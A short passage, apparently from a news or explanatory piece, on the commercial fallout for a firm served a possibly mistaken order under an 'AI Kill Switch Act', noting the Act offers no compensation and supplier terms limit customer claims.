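By Monday some of those hospitals may have cancelled their contracts. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation for a mistaken order, and suppliers' terms commonly limit what a customer can claim, so the firm could bear most of the loss even if it won its case completely.
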